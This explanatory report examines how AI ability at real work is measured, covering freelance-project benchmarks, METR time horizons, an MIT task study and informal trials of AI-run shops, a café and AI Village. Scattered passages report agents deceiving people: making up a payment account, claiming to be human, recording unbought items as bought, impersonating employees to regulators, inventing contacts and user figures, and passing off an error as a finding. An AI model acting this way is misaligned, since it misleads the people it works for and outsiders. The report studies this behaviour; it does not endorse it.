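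Programming has a more established kind of automated grading, in which other code checks whether a program does what it should. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared these checks with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The AI agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code was ready to use without changes, because of gaps in the agent's own tests, poor formatting or low overall quality. The agent was from early 2025, and later ones are much better programmers. But test suites still check how a program behaves, not how easily the people who maintain it can read and change it.

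### How much of the rise comes from the model

To do this work, a model needs a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, open files and work through repeated steps. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through the scaffold, the instructions, and the time and money they allow. Better elicitation can raise the score between two rounds of a test even when the model is the same.

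The first round of RLI tested the models under unfavorable conditions. Brand and Burnham report that agents had one hour in total for projects that took people 29 hours on average, on computers with little of the relevant software installed. Popular programs such as Photoshop do not run on the testers' Linux system, so agents had to use free alternatives. Some agents had to use a separate video model, Veo 3, which had trouble writing legible text.

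By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and supplied over 30 professional applications, along with a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. It ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and added a tool for clicking and typing on a desktop. It also added a worker-critic loop, in which one agent does the project, a second reviews the result as a demanding client would, and the first revises until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. The Center found this loop especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

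The extra time and software, as opposed to better models, explain only a small part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. The RLI team told Brand and Burnham that it had already extended the time limit and installed more software when it tested Claude Opus 4.5. That model scored only 4%, so the changes cannot have added more than four points to its score.

Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Opus 4.8, and most of that gap probably comes from the model. Both ran in Claude Code with the critic, in the same round. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 also cost more to run, and the Center set both limits so that most projects would finish within them.

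The increase from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8 is much harder to interpret, because the model, the scaffold and the critic all changed at once. The Center says that the critic improves results, but its July update has no scores for the same model with and without one. Running Opus 4.6 again with the July tools would help separate these effects. If it scored 7%, most of the increase would be due to the tools, and if it stayed at 4%, most would be due to the model. In the November results, Fable 5.2 scored about 20 points more than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No known scaffold change has had so large an effect on RLI, so the model probably accounts for most of the gap, provided that all three had comparable tools and budgets.

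GDPval directly measures the effect of elicitation. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work, for instance by turning files into images and looking at them. They also had it make four attempts and let another copy of GPT-5 choose the best. GPT-5 then inspected its files this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The stray black squares that had appeared in over half its PDFs disappeared. Experts' preference for its work rose by five percentage points. That is a worthwhile gain for so little effort, but it is small compared with the 26-point difference between the first GDPval results and those of February 2026.

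APEX-Agents may still understate what models can do. Its scaffold offers 79 tools, many of which repackage common programming libraries that the models can already use. Brand and Burnham suspect that an ordinary coding agent would score higher.

An employer has little reason to care whether the model or the scaffold did the work, since it can buy both. The difference matters a great deal to anyone extending the trend into 2027, because better models might keep arriving, but testers who have already raised a time limit from one hour to 24 would probably gain very little by raising it again.

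The budget also affects how much each accepted result costs. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on all 240 projects, its 38 accepted results would have cost $36,000, or about $950 each. The freelancers' average price was around $600. The actual cost was lower because most projects stopped short of the limit, but failed attempts still cost money. Mazeika and colleagues define autoflation as the percentage by which the total cost of a set of projects falls if a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable option for each. For example, if an AI does a $200 project acceptably for $20 and fails at an $800 one, the total falls from $1,000 to $820, and autoflation is 18%. The formula leaves out what the buyer spent on the failed attempt at the $800 project and on finding out that it had failed.

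### Would a perfect score mean that AI had replaced the jobs?

Brand and Burnham think it would not. They expect AI that scores highly on these benchmarks to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, where people spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking. They reason that the benchmark tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already decided what to make, gathered the files and written clear instructions, and someone else will check the result.

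This argument is sound for most of GDPval. An account manager who no longer writes quotes still has to find clients and deal with them when a delivery is late. The argument is weaker for RLI, because the project is often all that a client hires a freelancer to do. If the owner of the bathroom can get acceptable plans and pictures from an AI system, the owner can direct the work without hiring a freelancer.

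Mazeika and colleagues argue more broadly against treating AI as one more tool. An electronic calculator could do the work of people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't learn their next jobs. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have the general abilities to learn new jobs too, provided it hadn't overfitted, meaning that it had learned the test's particular projects instead of the underlying skills. To make overfitting harder, they keep 230 of the 240 projects private. But RLI covers only 23 kinds of freelance work, chosen partly because they are easy to display, so a perfect score would fall far short of showing that an AI could do all remote work.

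Another reply to Brand and Burnham is that researchers can add the missing realism. APEX-Agents already has cluttered folders, and Patwardhan and colleagues plan more interactive versions of GDPval. Epoch AI has gone further by testing models on its own staff's work. The idea comes from Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, in which one researcher tried to hand his regular tasks to AI agents. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) turned that idea into a set of tasks that require models to gather context and use tools as an employee would. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covers 11 tasks and six models.

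The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have sent back every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented this as a discovery about the models. A reviewer has to understand the experiment to find a mistake like that. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and they did not meet the standard either.

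Fable 5.2 therefore satisfies RLI's evaluators on about 41% of projects and falls short of the standard Epoch sets for its own staff. These results can't show how much of the difference is due to realism, because the tests also differ in subject, strictness and who grades them, and 11 tasks at one research group are a very small sample. A better way to measure the effect of realism is to give a model the same task with and without a tidy brief, as Patwardhan and colleagues did when they removed context from GDPval.

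The reply is right that testers can add clutter, vague instructions and company context, if an organisation will share its files and spend staff time on grading. It is harder to add a year-long working relationship, or the consequences of a mistake that nobody notices until a bathroom is half built. So far, adding realism has made the tests harder, but not too hard for AI models. Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making and still employs designers.

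## Does success on short tasks predict success on longer work?

The benchmarks described so far give one score for tasks of different lengths, which hides whether an AI system fails mainly on the long ones. If it does, testers could use the time a task takes people to measure its difficulty for AI, and estimate how a system would do on work longer than anything they had tested. METR's measurements on software tasks support this idea, but two studies covering a much wider range of work give it little support.

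### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. The horizon is therefore not the length of time an AI can work on its own, though people often read it that way.

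METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempt a task, and that METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's value instead. It then runs the AI six times on each task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

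log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80%. A more capable model has a higher α, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task doubles in length. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50% or 80%.

METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 over the 2.45 doublings from 25 to 137 minutes, so β, the drop per doubling, is about 0.57. An eight-hour task is another 1.81 doublings longer, which puts the log-odds at about −1.02 and the predicted success rate at 26%.

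A model with a 50% success rate overall can have very different chances of success on individual tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would not help with the tasks it always fails.

### How the horizon has grown, and why it is getting harder to measure

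From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter but followed a similar trend. METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, after it enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026. Recent growth has been faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a latest doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the seven-month rate. The article also reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

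The estimates for individual models have become much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and more of their durations were guesses. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks in its predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) and still could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

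In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some of METR's new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and that others need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models had still improved on this kind of task. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

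Measuring how long people take on longer tasks is expensive, because someone has to spend days or weeks on each attempt. Also, no program can mark open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling uncertain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could change if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

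Increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

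### A much flatter curve across the economy

Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, applied a similar method to 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. They first used GPT-4 to screen out tasks where it predicted that a language model would reduce the time needed by less than 10%. They collected up to two written examples of each remaining task, and five of 41 language models responded to each example. People with experience of the job gave over 60,000 ratings of the responses and estimated how long each task would take a person, which was between one and ten hours for most tasks.

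The raters scored each response from 1 to 9, based on how a hypothetical manager would view it. A score of 1 to 3 means the response isn't useful, and 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. A 7 is just good enough to use unedited, an 8 is as good as an average worker's response, and a 9 is better. Across all the models, 60% of responses scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

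Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the log-odds of scoring at least 7 by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the same increase lowers the log-odds of success by nearly 1.9, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 19%.

A time horizon is not very informative when the curve is this flat. Averaged over all the models, the fitted curve in the MIT study crosses 50% success at a task length of about 100 hours. It would reach 80% only for tasks shorter than three seconds, which is far outside the data. The same results therefore give a horizon of more than two working weeks or less than three seconds, depending on the success rate chosen.

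Doubling times have the same problem, because a short one can reflect a flat curve as much as fast progress. Mertens and colleagues report that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. Over the 15 months or so that they studied, the best models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to 70%, an increase of 0.44 in the log-odds. On their flat curve, an increase of 0.08 doubles the task length, so the length doubled more than five times. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the same improvement would have doubled it less than once. The success rates are a better guide to what changed for workers.

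Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. They call this pattern a rising tide, in contrast to crashing waves, in which AI goes quickly from failing at tasks of a certain length to succeeding at them. If the trend continues, the best models would produce usable responses for 88% to 97% of the tasks in the study by 2030. The researchers treat that as an upper bound, since progress may slow.

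The study covered only text-based work, and each model gave a single response, without going back to a client or working through a project over several days. No real manager accepted or rejected the responses. Raters imagined a manager's decision, and they may have been more lenient than someone who has to put their name to the document. Each response received about one rating on average, so there was little chance to average out individual raters' mistakes.

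### No decline on freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety looked for the same relationship in the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects instead of written responses. When it grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, success rates were flat or slightly higher for longer projects, so it decided not to report time horizons. Models failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

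The analysis is from July 2026, when the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed only 38 of the 240 projects. With so few passes, small differences between long and short projects could easily be due to chance. But a slope like GPT-5's on METR's tasks would probably have been visible, because success would fall from 30% on three-hour projects to 6% on 30-hour ones, or from 18 successes to about four in groups of 60 projects. The Center says the pattern may change as models improve, and Fable 5.2's much higher score should make any slope easier to detect.

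### Why the slopes differ

Length matters most when each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result. It will succeed on 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The decline will be much smaller if the system can notice and fix its mistakes, or if the steps are independent and someone can redo the bad ones. METR deliberately picks tasks that are hard to split into separate pieces. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. By contrast, a report that takes a person two days may need only one continuous piece of writing from a language model, especially if the prompt already contains the facts that the person would have spent most of that time finding.

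The mix of work in a test also affects how success changes with task length. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related fields, so a longer task is usually a harder version of a similar one. RLI mixes coding with music and architecture. If AI is good at a type of work that takes people a long time and bad at a type they do quickly, success will rise with length overall, even if longer projects are harder within each type. The mix of work can't fully explain the MIT results, because Mertens and colleagues also fitted separate curves for each family of occupations. In about half of the families, a tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate by between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points. They detected no effect in the others.

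Grading by people could also flatten the curve, because a person skimming a long document is more likely to miss an error than a person reading a short one. METR's scoring programs can fail a run for one wrong result, and longer work offers more chances to get something wrong. RLI's evaluators have at most 20 minutes per project, whether it took the freelancer three hours or 100. If they miss more errors in the long projects, the results will overstate how well the AI copes with length. But stricter standards alone don't make the curve steeper. When Mertens and colleagues counted only scores of 9 as successes, the slope was slightly flatter.

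The last difference is in how the researchers measured length. METR timed most of its tasks, which range from about one second to 30 hours. In the MIT study, most tasks fall within a factor of ten in length, and one rater reported each duration. Random errors in reported durations flatten the curve relating success to task length, because some tasks labelled long are really short and vice versa. As a rough estimate, errors would have to account for about 85% of the variation in reported (log) durations to make a slope like GPT-5's as shallow as the MIT study's. Errors probably explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

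Nobody has yet separated these causes. Researchers could do so by giving the same models METR's tasks and a set of O\*NET tasks, timing people on both, and having the same experts grade everything.

### Are METR's tasks too clean?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He starts from five differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every METR task. No task involves other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for a single mistake. The environment also stays the same unless the AI changes it.

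METR's researchers turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score the tasks that take people a minute or longer. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, since the messier tasks are closer to real work.

The 30% figure comes from models available in early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. If the messier tasks are also longer, some of the low score is due to their length. METR found that its results were fairly consistent across levels of messiness, which suggests that models were improving on both the messier and the less messy half of the tasks. But even the messier half contained nothing as messy as a project that has a changing brief and must satisfy three departments, so this consistency may not extend to most office work.

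Witkin also objects to how METR measured human completion times. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On a few issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. If engineers who know the code are the right comparison, a five-hour horizon might correspond to an hour or less of their time.

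METR accepts that its task times fit a new hire or freelancer better than an experienced employee. Some of Witkin's critics reply that the trend in horizons matters more than their level. He answers that experts might speed up long tasks more than short ones, in which case horizons are growing more slowly than they appear to be. The opposite is also plausible, since a newcomer has time to learn the code during a month-long project but not during a ten-minute task. An engineer who already knew the code would then have less of an advantage on longer tasks, and horizons measured in that engineer's hours would grow faster than METR's. METR would need to time both groups on long tasks to settle this.

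METR found similar exponential growth in fields outside software, which gives the trend some support. The horizons differed widely between fields, however, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. The faster doubling times may therefore not apply to work that is hard to check.

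The most direct evidence on messiness comes from AI companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models. At 80% success, Naam puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The horizons implied by METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

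This is good evidence that success on tidy software tasks overstates success on the work that staff hand over to AI. The factor of 33 is much less reliable. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of capabilities, not from METR's own tests of those models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a quarter of requests at every length are impossible or too vague to satisfy, even a perfect system would succeed on only 75% of requests and so have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this objection, but a ratio of horizons is still a poor way to express the gap. Success rates on tasks of similar length would be easier to interpret.

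### From hours-long tasks to a job

A model with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do the job of someone who works eight hours a day. METR gives three reasons: its task times are for people with little context, its tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

An AI doesn't always need a long time horizon to take over much of a job. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, a translator who handles 250 contracts a year and spends six hours on each spends 1,500 hours a year on them, but an AI that took over the drafting would need to handle six-hour tasks, not 1,500-hour ones. Many jobs consist largely of short tasks like this, so asking when the horizon will reach a working year can make those jobs look safer than they are.

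Reliability would matter more to the agency. If a system had a 50% chance of producing an acceptable draft of each contract, independently of the others, it would produce five acceptable drafts in a row about 3% of the time. With an 80% chance, it would do so about 33% of the time. Unless the agency could tell in advance which contracts would go wrong, a reviser would have to check them all.

What the translator learns about a client from one contract also helps with the next. An AI system could store notes about each client, but a test that starts each task from scratch doesn't measure how well the system would choose what to keep.

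METR encountered a similar limit with Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this conclusion on all the evidence, because the 38 hard tasks alone could not have shown it.

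## What can be learned from trying a system out informally?

In an informal trial, someone tries an AI system on work they choose, without a sampling plan, a control condition or independent grading. A translator might give a system last week's contract and compare its translation with the one she sent the client. Epoch AI's test on its staff's work grew out of a trial like this. Journalists have tried to trick AI shopkeepers, companies have let agents run real businesses, and one group has had agents working in public since 2025. Such trials can show that something is possible, but they show little about how often it happens.

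### An AI shopkeeper

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

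Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to provide harmful items, but it lost money. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to many people who asked, announced that it would stop, and started again within days. On 31 March and 1 April it claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver products. Anthropic could not explain what had triggered this.

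Anthropic thought that better instructions and tools would fix many of the mistakes. Its *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But so much changed at once that the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and was instructed to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. One new agent acted as chief executive and another designed merchandise. The staff who used the shop had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

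Anthropic believes that making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most useful changes, and that the chief executive may have done more harm than good. Discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, though nobody tested it by running the shop with and without the chief executive.

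The agents still made mistakes that a human shopkeeper probably would not. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and the chief executive were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, who found ways to get products for free.

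In June 2026, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said of the original vending machine that he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in that conclusion because Andon Labs has since released software for running companies with AI agents. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the remark and describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked another Andon agent to buy supplies for a conference. The agent turned down an improper request on forged hotel letterhead, but it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson said that the agent works well on one task at a time but struggles with a hundred in parallel.

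### One café under two headlines

In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona had a budget of $21,000 and hired human baristas. Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reported on 12 May that Mona was driving the café out of business, with $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 of the budget gone. Three days later, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) put the café's revenue for two weeks at about $4,659.

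These figures don't conflict, because one headline reflects spending, including setup costs, and the other reflects revenue. Two deals also brought in a good part of the revenue. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it. If the two-week total includes both deals, they made up about 27% of it. A café with a human manager might not have attracted either.

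By November there was half a year of sales to judge by, which is much better evidence than any two weeks. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more. It is still hard to know how much of this is due to Mona, because plenty of new cafés lose money and nobody opened a similar one nearby with the same budget and a human manager.

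Some of what Mona did is informative even without a comparison to the average café. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. A single email of that kind shows that an agent with this set-up can impersonate an employee to a regulator.

An informal trial can also leave it unclear who is doing the work. Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, handles hiring, stock and prices, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). By September the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk there as saying, "It's almost like I'm running the store". If the clerk is right, even a profit would have been weak evidence that Luna could run a shop.

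### Agents in public

AI Village, a project of the organisation AI Digest, gives AI agents their own computers and a shared goal, and lets the public watch. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how it began in 2025, when four agents spent 30 days raising money for charity while people talked to them in a group chat. The agents raised about $2,000. A year later, much more capable agents tried again and raised $510.

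In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the fall in donations mainly to the audience. Viewers had been the main donors, and fewer people followed the second attempt. AI Digest had also closed the chat to humans, so nobody could prompt or help the agents. Anyone who measured ability by the money raised would wrongly conclude that AI had got worse.

The agents' behaviour is a better guide to progress. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and hallucinated having a phone or a budget, while the later GPT-5.2 had not shown these problems. o3 also invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that it was real, which wasted eight hours of their time, according to the AI Village blog.

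Even a correct count of successes can mislead. In 2025 the agents succeeded in recruiting 39 people for an experiment of their own design, a goal that AI Digest's *Research Robots* describes. But they did the research itself badly. As jeybird248 points out in *Literature Review*, they forgot to include the experimental condition, the difference in treatment that an experiment tests.

### What one result shows, and what ten show

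One success shows that a system can do a task in that setting, if the result is good and nobody else did the hard part, so it refutes the claim that AI can't do the task at all. One failure refutes the claim that the system always gets the task right, which matters a great deal if a mistake could be dangerous. But it doesn't show that AI can't do the task, because the cause may be a poor prompt, a missing tool or an old version of the model. Claudius, for example, sold cubes at a loss before it had a tool that always displayed their purchase price.

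A single trial can't establish how often a system succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success is compatible with any true success rate above 5%, and one failure with any rate below 95%.

Ten attempts help less than people tend to expect. Suppose our translator tries a system on ten contracts and nine drafts are acceptable. The simple standard-error formula gives a 95% range of 71% to 109% for the true success rate, but a rate can't exceed 100%, so she needs an exact method. That method gives a range of about 55% to 99.7%, so the system might fail on nearly half of her contracts or on almost none. The lower limit is 55% because at that rate she would see nine or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is 99.7% because at that rate she would see nine or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

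If all ten drafts are acceptable, the calculation is simpler. With a true success rate of *p*, the chance of ten successes in a row is *p*¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.74. She therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 26%. (This bound is one-sided because the question is only how bad the system could be.) She would need 59 successes in a row to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

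AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude agents in AI Village sent dozens of emails to outside organisations, some with invented figures for how many people used their product. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, and AI Digest suggested it might be the most reliable model in the Village. But seven truthful emails in a row are compatible with a model that writes false ones up to 35% of the time.

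Small samples are even worse for comparing systems. If two equally good systems each tried ten tasks, a gap at least as large as nine successes to six would appear by chance about 30% of the time.

These figures, like the earlier range for 100 translation drafts, hold only if the sample is close to random. The translator may learn little more from ten contracts that come from the same client and use the same template than from one.

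### Why reported cases are unusual

People rarely choose tasks at random. Enthusiasts tend to pick tasks that AI is likely to do well, while sceptics may pick puzzles it is known to fail. Anthropic's staff tried to make Claudius misbehave, so its shop probably faced far more manipulation than an ordinary one would.

Retries can make a system look more reliable than it is. If a system gets a task right 30% of the time and someone tries up to five times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Retrying is fine when a good result is easy to recognise, as with a program that either runs or crashes. But a screenshot of a success doesn't show which attempt it came from, so readers need to know how many attempts there were.

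When people try out a system informally, they publish the striking cases. If 1,000 people try a task at which a system succeeds 2% of the time, about 20 of them will have an impressive result to share, and the other 980 will have little reason to post anything. Embarrassing failures spread too, because an AI shopkeeper that claims to be wearing a blazer makes a better story than one that prices a bag of crisps correctly. So the published cases can make a system seem both more brilliant and more foolish than it usually is.

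The person grading the work usually knows that AI produced it. Someone who has spent an evening getting a system to work may grade generously, and a translator worried about losing clients may grade harshly. Informal trials also often lack a human result for comparison, so a mistake that many professionals make too can look like a weakness specific to AI.

A small comparison group only partly solves this. In August 2025, Anthropic had two teams of employees who were not robotics experts try to get a robot dog to carry out various tasks. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that the team with access to Claude did more, and did it faster. With just one team on each side, some of the difference could be due to who was on the teams.

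Accounts of informal trials also tend to leave out human effort. A person who says that a system wrote a report in two minutes may not mention the hour they spent checking it. Claudius and the other agents in Anthropic's shop still needed a great deal of human support, some of it to get them out of trouble with customers, and Anthropic doesn't say how many hours this took.

### Asking hundreds of people

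A survey can collect many people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Because a person can finish many extra tasks that matter little, METR also asked how much more valuable the respondents' work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

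That range comes from asking the same people in three ways. One question was how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. The typical gain was either 40% or 100%, depending on the wording. METR had expected some of the questions to give roughly equivalent answers, and was surprised when they didn't.

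With 349 people, chance matters much less than with ten contracts, but a larger sample doesn't reduce bias. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. If people who get a lot out of AI are also more willing to answer questions about it, the result would be just as inflated with ten times as many respondents recruited the same way.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about METR's earlier trial, in which people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR leans weakly towards thinking that knowing this made the staff's answers more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

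METR also examined seven people who had reported a gain of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work it could check, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because what they described didn't match its sense of what agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. METR couldn't clearly confirm any of the seven claims, but extreme answers are likely to contain the most errors, so this check can't show how far off the median is.

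### Using records instead of memories

METR tried to avoid relying on memory by analysing 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR divided that estimate by the time the person spent and found a time saving of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

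METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff became, because people turn to Claude Code when they expect it to help and the transcripts don't cover the rest of the day. If someone works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings, they do 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times. Some of the work would also never have happened without AI, including about three and a half of the eight pieces METR sampled from one staff member.

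Both numbers in the division are uncertain. METR checked the model's time estimates against only 34 human ones. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones but mostly longer, which inflates the saving. For the time people actually spent, METR counted every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. This method can miss time spent checking the agent's work, because half an hour of reading its code without typing would not count.

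When several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts. An estimate based on a detailed record is therefore not necessarily more conservative than a person's impression. But METR's staff may be unusually cautious, given what they know about such estimates.

### Why informal trials are still worth running

The simplest argument for informal trials is that they are fast. Anyone with access to a new model can try it on real work the same afternoon, but the model may be out of date by the time researchers have built a benchmark with carefully timed human work.

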